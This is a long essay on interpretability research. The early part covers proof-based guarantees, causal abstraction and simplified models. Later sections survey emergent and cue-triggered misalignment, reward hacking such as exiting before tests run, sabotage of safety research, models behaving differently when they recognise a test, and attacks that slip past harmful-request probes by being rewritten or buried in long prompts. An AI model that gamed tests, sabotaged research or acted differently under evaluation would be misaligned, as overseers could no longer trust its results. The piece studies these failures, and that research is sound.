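The networks are equally accurate in all three rows, however. A guarantee of 70.2% means that the proof can't rule out errors on the other 29.8% of inputs, though the mechanism may still work on them. Predicting that a network will output the largest number is right 99.92% of the time. The table therefore shows how much accuracy is lost in certifying a general explanation from the weights, which can be much more than is lost in relying on it.

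Part of that loss in accuracy came from the team's algebra. A cruder version of the sub-cubic proof finds the worst case for two parts of the network separately, even when no single input could produce both. It guaranteed only 34.9% accuracy, although it took about as many operations as the better version. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was also usually higher when the simplified mechanism was more faithful to the network.

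The proofs are also general in that the same argument works for all 151 networks, and the team checked it on 604 more with inputs of various lengths. But researchers have to repeat the calculation for each network's weights, much as they fill in the details of a general mechanism for each case.

### How small errors grow

The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers). Each matrix is mostly a simple pattern, plus a remainder that looks like noise. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, the remainders together changed the difference between any two competing scores by less than 1.85. This error is small compared with the average increase in score from one number to the next, which is about 7 on the same scale.

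But to find the figure of 1.85, they had to multiply the matrices, which is the long calculation that a compact proof is meant to avoid. When they instead bounded the size of each remainder and multiplied the bounds, they could guarantee only that the error was below 2,732. The scores span about 440, so an error that large could make the head attend to any number.

The limit is so high because the calculation has to assume that the errors reinforce one another as much as possible at every step, which they don't do in the real network. A better technique reduced the limit to 97, but proofs that used it still guaranteed only about 30% accuracy. A longer calculation reduced the limit to 5.7.

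The problem is worse in networks with many layers. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) gives a formula for how the limit on the error passes from layer to layer:

ε(l) ≤ K(l) × ε(l − 1) + n(l).

Here ε(l) is the limit on the error after layer l, K(l) is the most the layer can magnify a difference in its input, and n(l) is the new error it adds. Suppose every layer can double an error and adds 0.1 of its own. The limit is 0.1 after the first layer, 0.3 after the second, 0.7 after the third, and more than 400 after the twelfth.

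Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If they are right, some of the loss in accuracy is unavoidable. But they haven't proved it, and their progress from 2,732 to 97 shows how much a limit can depend on the technique.

Later work has confirmed that understanding the mechanism helps, but it has not solved this problem. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), Wu and colleagues studied networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical tasks, and found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter guarantee for a proof of the same length. The 2026 paper addresses the need to write each proof by hand by showing how to turn any *crosscoder* into a proof. A crosscoder is a component trained to reconstruct the activations of many layers from one set of features. For a story-writing model with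 33 million parameters, the method gave informative bounds for single MLP layers but not for the whole model.

Some error arises because several features can affect the same neuron, whose output is then not simply the sum of their separate effects. Penalising such overlaps in training raised the strongest feature's average share of a neuron's input from 30% to 60%, with almost no loss in how well the crosscoder reconstructed the model, but raising it to 92% increased the reconstruction error by 25%. Other training methods might give a different trade-off.

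### Testing an algorithm by swapping values

A guarantee of accuracy covers a network's answers, but an explanation should also describe how the network reaches them. Causal abstraction formalizes the kind of test that Méloux and colleagues used on their small XOR networks. Researchers match each intermediate variable in a proposed algorithm to a part of the network. The algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network if intervening on each part has the effect that the algorithm predicts for intervening on the matching variable.

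Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, tested this with interchange interventions, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm says in advance what the patched network should output. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the test to a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. One hypothesis is that the network first computes P = X + Y and then adds Z. A single test of it could run as follows:

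1. Run the network on 4 + 6 + 8 and store the activations matched to P. If the hypothesis is right, they represent 10.
2. Run the network on 1 + 2 + 3, but replace the same activations with the stored ones.
3. The algorithm predicts 10 + 3 = 13, so the test succeeds if the network outputs 13.

If the activations represented Y + Z instead, the network would output 1 + 14 = 15. Both algorithms give 18 and 6 for the original sums, so only the swap can tell them apart. Researchers repeat the test for many pairs of inputs and calculate the

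interchange intervention accuracy = swaps on which network and algorithm agree / all swaps tried.

A hypothesis can score perfectly by specifying very little. If P is the finished total, the algorithm predicts 18, and the network will also output 18 as long as the swapped activations carry everything its answer depends on. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model. It passed every test at every layer but didn't explain how the network reaches its answer.

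The other hypotheses were more informative. The network kept the three numbers separate in its early layers and had added them all by layer 11. In the layers between, no hypothesis except the trivial one was fully accurate. P = X + Y was more accurate than the other partial sums, probably because the network processes its input from left to right and has no access to Z when it processes Y.

A hypothesis that passes, say, 70% of its tests is hard to interpret. Pîslar and colleagues point out that it might be mostly right or completely misleading. Geiger and colleagues had dealt with this by searching for the largest set of inputs among which every swap succeeded. The resulting explanation is perfectly accurate but covers fewer inputs, and a single failed swap is enough to rule out a set.

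### Combining local explanations

Pîslar and colleagues propose a more flexible solution that uses different algorithms for different inputs. For example, a network might add X and Y first when X is at most 3, and add Y and Z first when X is between 4 and 6. For larger values of X, the combined model uses the trivial algorithm. They define the *strength* of a combination as the share of inputs that it assigns to algorithms other than the trivial one. Their method sets a minimum interchange accuracy and then searches for the strongest combination that meets it.

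They also trained GPT-2 small to say whether expressions such as "not (not True and False)" are true. There are 64 such expressions. In layer 10, no single algorithm covered more than half of them with perfect accuracy, but one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When the researchers required only 80% accuracy, single algorithms and combinations alike covered all 64.

For any fixed set of algorithms, accuracy necessarily trades off against coverage. An assignment that passes a 95% accuracy threshold also passes a 90% threshold, so raising the threshold can never increase the number of inputs that the best assignment covers. The researchers covered more expressions without losing any accuracy by adding an algorithm to the set, but this made the explanation longer, because it now needed more than one algorithm and a way of choosing between them.

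A rule about the size of X would resemble the repayment rule in the gift example. The search result is more like the list of five offices, because it gives the inputs assigned to each algorithm but doesn't identify what they have in common. That is manageable when researchers can try all 1,000 sums or all 64 expressions. For ordinary prompts, they would need a rule that selects the algorithm before they test the prompt. Otherwise, they could make almost any result fit by choosing the algorithm afterwards. The search also scores each algorithm only on swaps between inputs in its own group, so it doesn't test what happens when a value from one group replaces a value in another.

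### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

An explanation that fits every available input may still fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to predict closing brackets in nested sequences such as "([]{})". The sequences had up to 20 kinds of bracket and ten levels of nesting. The transformers calculated each bracket's nesting depth, then attended to the most recent bracket still open.

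The team simplified the numbers that determine where the second layer attends, keeping only the strongest patterns in them. With four dimensions left, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. The simplification seems to have preserved whether a bracket's depth was odd or even but lost finer distinctions that the network needed for new arrangements.

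A different simplification erred in the opposite direction, and a researcher relying on it would have overestimated the network. When the researchers made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring bracket, the simplified network matched the original except on sequences nested more deeply than those in training, where it did slightly better. Similarly, the circuit for indirect objects outperformed GPT-2 on prompts with repeated names.

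Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to continue Java code. In the most striking case, they simplified a single attention head and tested predictions of words that had already appeared in the code. The simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of these predictions in Java, but on as few as 61% in programming languages it had not seen. More deeply nested Java code produced no clear gap, so a change of setting does not always reduce agreement.

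These results do not show that a short explanation must fail on new inputs. The team suggests that some gaps might close if researchers fitted the simplification to more varied data. But a method that keeps only the strongest patterns in the network's activations will discard weaker ones that may be important for unfamiliar inputs. The experiments also used small models and simplified only one component at a time.

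Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the stand-ins that researchers use to read features from larger language models. They paraphrased sentences and compared the 20 strongest features before and after, measuring overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. In the worst layer of one GPT-2 stand-in, replacing one word with a synonym reduced the overlap from 1 to 0.27, and rephrasing the whole sentence reduced it to 0.05. Other stand-ins were more stable, with overlaps of up to 0.70 in their worst layer after one synonym replacement.

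One response is to certify the range of inputs that a finding covers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) starts with an observation about attention on one input, such as which tokens receive the most, and calculates whether it must also hold for every input within a set distance. The scope of such a finding is known, though it may be small.

### Scope and simplicity as virtues

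When no explanation is best in every respect, researchers need some way to choose. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) draws on four accounts from the philosophy of science to list *explanatory virtues*, properties it treats as signs that an explanation is true. These include accuracy, simplicity and the use of general laws. Another is being *hard to vary*, which means that small changes would make the explanation worse, so nobody can easily adjust it to fit awkward results. The list also includes *fruitfulness*, which is success on data that was not available when the explanation was proposed. Friedman and colleagues' simplified models were accurate on familiar data but not very fruitful.

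Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat scope as *unification*, which they define as the expected value of

log [P(all observations | E) / product of P(each observation | E)],

where E is the explanation. Suppose that, according to E, a model will copy the false word on both of two prompts or on neither, with equal probability. Each outcome has a probability of 1/2, so multiplying them gives 1/4. But E gives each of the two permitted pairs a probability of 1/2. The ratio is 2, which is one bit of unification, because someone who sees the first result can predict the second.

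The formula measures how much one case reveals about another, not how many cases an explanation covers. A covering law that entails every outcome gives each a probability of 1, so the ratio is also 1 and the unification is zero, however many cases the law covers. Someone who has the law and the starting conditions has nothing left to learn from other cases. Fruitfulness is closer to scope, at least when the new data come from a different setting. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rank fruitfulness among the three most important virtues, with simplicity and being hard to vary.

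Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation mentions, the length of its description, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These can rank explanations differently. An account of GPT-2 small in terms of its 12 layers mentions few entities, but a description of what each layer does might contain millions of numbers. How much accuracy is lost by choosing a simpler explanation therefore depends partly on the measure, and they consider the right measure an open question.

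They rate circuits poorly for unification, because researchers usually study them one at a time and have few principles for predicting which circuits a network will contain. Merullo and colleagues' work on attention heads shared between tasks is a partial exception. They also think compact proofs are promising because they test accuracy and simplicity together, but say nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

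### Which costs are unavoidable

A counting argument shows that short explanations of most possible networks must lose some accuracy. There are 2⁶⁴ ways to label the 64 logical expressions true or false, but fewer than 2⁴¹ descriptions of 40 bits or less, so these descriptions can exactly capture at most about one labelling in eight million. But a trained network's labelling is not random, and the correct labelling follows from a few rules of logic. The count is therefore little guide to how much accuracy a short explanation of a trained network must lose.

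Ladner and Althoff's experiments show that the performance of existing methods can be a misleading guide to how much accuracy a simpler explanation must lose. They calculated a guaranteed upper limit on the difference between a model's activations and the stand-in's version of them, for all inputs close to a given sentence. In GPT-2, both this limit and the largest differences they could find rose in later layers, so crude calculation was not the only cause of the limit's rise. When they retrained one stand-in to stay close to the model across all these inputs, the limit fell by about 90% and the stand-in used 81% fewer features at a time. The stand-in became both simpler and more faithful, so its earlier loss of faithfulness was not needed to keep it simple.

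Even after the retraining, Ladner and Althoff could guarantee for only two or three of the 20 strongest features that they would stay among the strongest when the wording changed. They attribute this instability to GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-word prediction 21% of the time when a single word was replaced with a synonym. If a network responds differently to sentences that mean the same thing, an accurate explanation has to include those differences, however good the method of interpretation.

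## Explaining behaviour that changes between deployment contexts

Two uses of a commercial model can differ far more than two prompts that differ only by a synonym. The model may be chatting, coding, handling a context of a million tokens, or undergoing a safety test. If it behaves well in one of these settings but misbehaves in another, researchers need to identify the contexts in which it misbehaves.

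Developers who call a model safe to release are predicting how it will behave. Explaining a past output is a different task, since people can explain events they could not have predicted, as Elster pointed out. Developers can predict a model's answer to an existing prompt just by running the model, but a safety claim also covers prompts that nobody has written yet.

If P(*c*) is the share of use that takes place in context *c*, and r(*c*) is how often the model misbehaves there, then

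overall rate = sum over all contexts *c* of P(*c*) × r(*c*).

Suppose a model never misbehaves in ordinary conversations, but one in every 1,000 conversations is of an unusual kind, and the model misbehaves in 20% of those. The overall rate is 0.02%, or 2,000 failures in ten million conversations, and a test using only ordinary conversations would find none of them. Someone who fully explained one of the 2,000 failures would still not know how common that kind of conversation is, or which other kinds have the same effect.

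### From rats to humans

Biologists have a similar problem, discussed by the philosopher Daniel Steel in *Across the Boundaries*, when they study rats to learn about people. As Trott explains in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, the simplest policy is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. But people who know little about two populations have few specific reasons for doubt, so under this policy, the less they know, the more freely they can extrapolate. The alternative is to ask for evidence that the same mechanism operates in both populations. This leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle, in which anyone who knew enough about humans to establish that the mechanism is the same would not need to study rats.

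Steel's solution is *comparative process tracing*, in which researchers work out the stages of a process in the animal, then compare it with humans only at the stages where a difference is likely and would matter. For example, aflatoxins cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. The first phase of metabolism is similar in all three species, but in the second phase mice detoxify aflatoxins very effectively, while rats and humans do not. Rats are therefore the better guide to humans, and researchers could learn this without deliberately exposing anyone to aflatoxins.

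Suppose the process is X → A → B → C → Y. If X has no other route to Y, and any important difference at A or B would also show up at C, then comparing C is enough.

*Models and mechanisms*, which also proposes comparative process tracing, says that an account of extrapolation must allow for causally relevant differences between the two populations. For example, human cells formed more of the harmful complexes between aflatoxin and DNA than rat cells did, which suggests that the effect in rats is a lower limit for humans. Trott notes that this comparison is weakened by the human cells being outside the body and the rat cells inside it.

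Steel also warns that an intervention can change the system it acts on. In one Malaysian village, an irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year, and at first poorer villagers benefited. But landowners then had to harvest quickly, so they rented machines instead of hiring labourers, who earned less as a result. An accurate account of how the village worked before the project would not have described how it worked afterwards.

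### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the answers had security flaws that nobody had requested. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to a set of 48. When the prompts in the training data asked for insecure code for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared.

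At OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause inside GPT-4o.

1. They used a sparse autoencoder, a component that breaks a model's activations into features, and obtained 2.1 million of them.
2. They compared each feature's average activity before and after fine-tuning on bad code or bad advice, and selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
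3. They steered the model with these features, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations. They kept the ten that most strongly increased misalignment in the original model and could also reduce it in the fine-tuned ones.
4. They interpreted these ten by reading the texts that activated them most.

The feature with the strongest effect, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other features respond to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice. These characters also behave badly on other subjects.

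This explains why narrow training has broad effects. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) goes further, claiming that such features modify behaviour "across almost all contexts". Nadaf provides causal evidence from a different model, Qwen2.5-14B. He found a small set of persona directions in its activations before any harmful fine-tuning. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding them to the original model produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers. But removing the persona directions during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so the result does not isolate what makes the misalignment broad.

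Two studies also provide evidence against a single general mechanism. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not increase its factual errors. Other features could cause those errors. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) studied a related effect and found different features in different domains, with no single "evilness" direction.

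Internal features can help forecast some behaviour. When 5% of the training data was bad, the model still scored zero on the misalignment test, but its toxic persona feature was already more active. Models trained on larger shares of bad data scored above zero. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's activations on test questions before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

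Nadaf took a reading at the first step of training that correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the model's preferences on each question later shifted, but most of this correlation reflected how easily each question's answers shift under any training. The reading was slightly higher for insecure code than for the same code with an educational purpose, but the finished models did not differ in the expected way. Those trained on insecure code gave 1.8% to 5.2% misaligned answers, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version.

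### Misalignment that depends on a cue

Developers can reduce emergent misalignment by fine-tuning the model again on good data. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1%. Developers can also dilute the bad data with good data, or add an *inoculation prompt* during training, which presents the bad behaviour as requested.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that all three methods can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned.

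They also mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, less than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to the usual questions were misaligned. When the model was asked to write its answer as a Python string, the figure rose to 25.0%, and it reached 22.3% in a model trained on only 20% insecure code. Further training on 10,000 good examples reduced misalignment much more, but 0.41% of answers were still misaligned when the model was asked for a Python string, about ten times the rate without that request.

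Betley and colleagues thought the educational version of the insecure code was harmless because the requests gave the model an innocent reason to write bad code. That explanation held only where researchers had tested it. When Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions into prompts about preparing a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on this data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o models trained on the same data.

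If researchers know only that a request for a Python string triggers misalignment in one version of GPT-4o, they have a determinate local finding of the kind that concerned Persson. They can extend it to a more general rule, that misalignment returns when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. This rule is more like the repayment rule in the gift example, since it is based on what the fishing trip and the Python string have in common.

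It is hard to know what counts as a resemblance. In one experiment, the inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The behaviour it was meant to suppress came back under that prompt, but also under "Never adopt any unexpected characters". Few people would have predicted that the opposite instruction would be a trigger, and the cues are even harder to guess without knowing what was in the training data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) argues that researchers have focused too narrowly on internal representations and should study the training data instead. This is good advice, at least for forecasting, because researchers can use the data to decide which contexts to test.

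An Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in late 2025 found a similar pattern in more realistic training. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train models on coding tasks that allowed cheating, known as *reward hacking*. For example, a program might exit before the tests run so that no test can fail. Models that learned to cheat also became misaligned in other ways, such as sabotaging safety research. Dubiński and colleagues report that safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. A correct explanation of why the model had become safe in chat would therefore have been misleading about how it behaved as an agent.

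MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that inoculation prompts reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%. Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found that the prompts worked in Llama 3.3 70B. They note that *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) found no measurable benefit in the models it tested. But a reply to a reader in the discussion of that work agrees that low rates of misalignment and wide error bars make it hard to draw conclusions about inoculation.

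Jose and Stastny also tested a prediction from this explanation of inoculation. If inoculation works because the model takes cheating to be acceptable, teaching the model in advance that cheating is acceptable should work too. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, and the model then defended this view, even in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents. The prediction was therefore wrong for documents, although the explanation had seemed to fit prompts.

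Comparative process tracing suggests another way to extend these findings. The persona features come late in the process, after the model has read the prompt but before it has answered. Developers could compare how active the features are in real use and in tests, without having to guess every cue. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment that appeared only with a cue in models trained on just 5% insecure code. The early rise in the toxic persona feature may therefore reveal a tendency that the usual questions miss, although the two results come from different experiments.

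This method works only if misbehaviour can't occur without the monitored features, and the evidence that different domains involve different features suggests that it sometimes can. Attempts to fix the problem can also change the process behind it. After Nadaf edited a misaligned model's weights to remove the persona directions, the misalignment could still return, with most of the removed structure re-forming in the same place.

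### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the results will overstate how well it behaves in use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) cites a 2026 Anthropic document reporting that an outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment. The evaluator considered the results unreliable because the model had so often said it was being tested.

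Heidari and colleagues studied six models with public weights. They took 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work by Hua and colleagues, in which one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They averaged the difference in activations to get a direction *v*, and scored any new prompt by

score = *a* · *v*,

where *a* is the model's activation at the last token. A high score means that the prompt looks like real use. They then compared real conversations with questions from a benchmark of honesty. In every model, at the best layer, a randomly chosen conversation scored higher than a randomly chosen test question more than 70% of the time, where chance would be 50%. At several other layers, the result was below chance.

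They also checked that a random direction separated the prompts less well. However, real conversations and benchmark questions also differ in style and subject, and a direction that tracked one of those differences could pass the same check.

The models' internal representations poorly predicted what they said. At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it recognised a test, and the correlation between a prompt's internal score and such signs never exceeded 0.19. Steering three of the models towards the "test" side of the direction made them mention tests more often, but this does not show whether steering also makes them behave more safely.

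Studies disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes work by Abdelnabi and Salem, who steered this awareness and found that the size and direction of the change in safety-relevant behaviour varied between models. Schoen and colleagues found that adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly, whereas Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently, which may help to explain the disagreement.

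Finding the trigger in one model does not establish even a weak law about other models, because the direction of the effect can differ between them. It is also hard to extend the finding from tests of a model to its deployment, because any situation researchers set up to see how the model behaves when it is not being tested is itself a test. This is a severe form of the extrapolator's circle.

One partial solution is to make a model treat a test as real use. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. They could check that this worked because they had trained in the difference and knew what to look for. With an ordinary model, researchers would first have to show that the adjusted activations match those in real use.

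Researchers can also replay prompts from real use. A model computes the same activations for the same input, whoever sends it, so it can distinguish a test from use only if the inputs differ. Researchers who replay a recorded conversation exactly can therefore observe the model as it was in use. But this covers only situations that have already arisen, and the most serious ones may be rare. If the model acts through tools, researchers also have to simulate the results of any action it did not take the first time.

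### Probes on longer inputs

The direction that Heidari and colleagues used is a simple probe, which they built from 16 pairs of artificial prompts and then applied to much more varied ones. Companies do the same on a larger scale when they train probes to detect harmful requests. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained at Google DeepMind to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The team trained most of them only on fairly short prompts, then tested them on long ones made by inserting an attack request before, after or among large amounts of computer code. Harmless long prompts in the tests averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

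The table gives some of their results. "Rewritten attacks" are short requests that another model disguised as part of a story.

| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 47.56% |
| Weighted average (attention) | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 43.39% |
| The same, trained on long prompts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 35.50% |
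| Highest-scoring tokens (one version) | 9.51% | 0.0% | 82.14% | 38.52% |
| Highest average in a ten-token window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 42.46% |

The first row has a simple explanation. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in an attack request scores +10, and every token of ordinary code scores −1. On its own, the request averages +10. Surrounded by 899,900 tokens of code, it gives

(100 × 10 − 899,900 × 1) / 900,000 ≈ −1,

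which is the same as for code alone. The attention probe gives more weight to tokens that seem relevant, but 900,000 slightly relevant tokens can presumably still outweigh 100 very relevant ones.

Taking only the highest score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely as prompts get longer. Suppose each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of a score high enough to raise an alarm. If the tokens were independent, a prompt of 1,000 tokens would cause a false alarm 0.1% of the time, and one of 900,000 tokens 59% of the time. Averaging over short windows is a compromise that reduces the effect of an isolated high score while still letting a whole request stand out.

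This is the clearest case of an explanation that extends beyond the setting where researchers found it. Dilution follows from how the probe combines its scores, so it should affect long medical records as well as long programs. Kramár and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to design probes that worked on long prompts despite being trained only on short ones. They could write long prompts, so they could also check the result directly. Training on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

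The explanation covers only changes in length. The window probe missed 8.58% of short attacks in their plain form, but 42.46% of rewritten ones. No probe was best on every kind of prompt, and the team's improvements did not greatly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. Once a probe is in use, attackers have a reason to look for wording that it misses, so its miss rate on earlier attacks may underestimate its miss rate on later ones.
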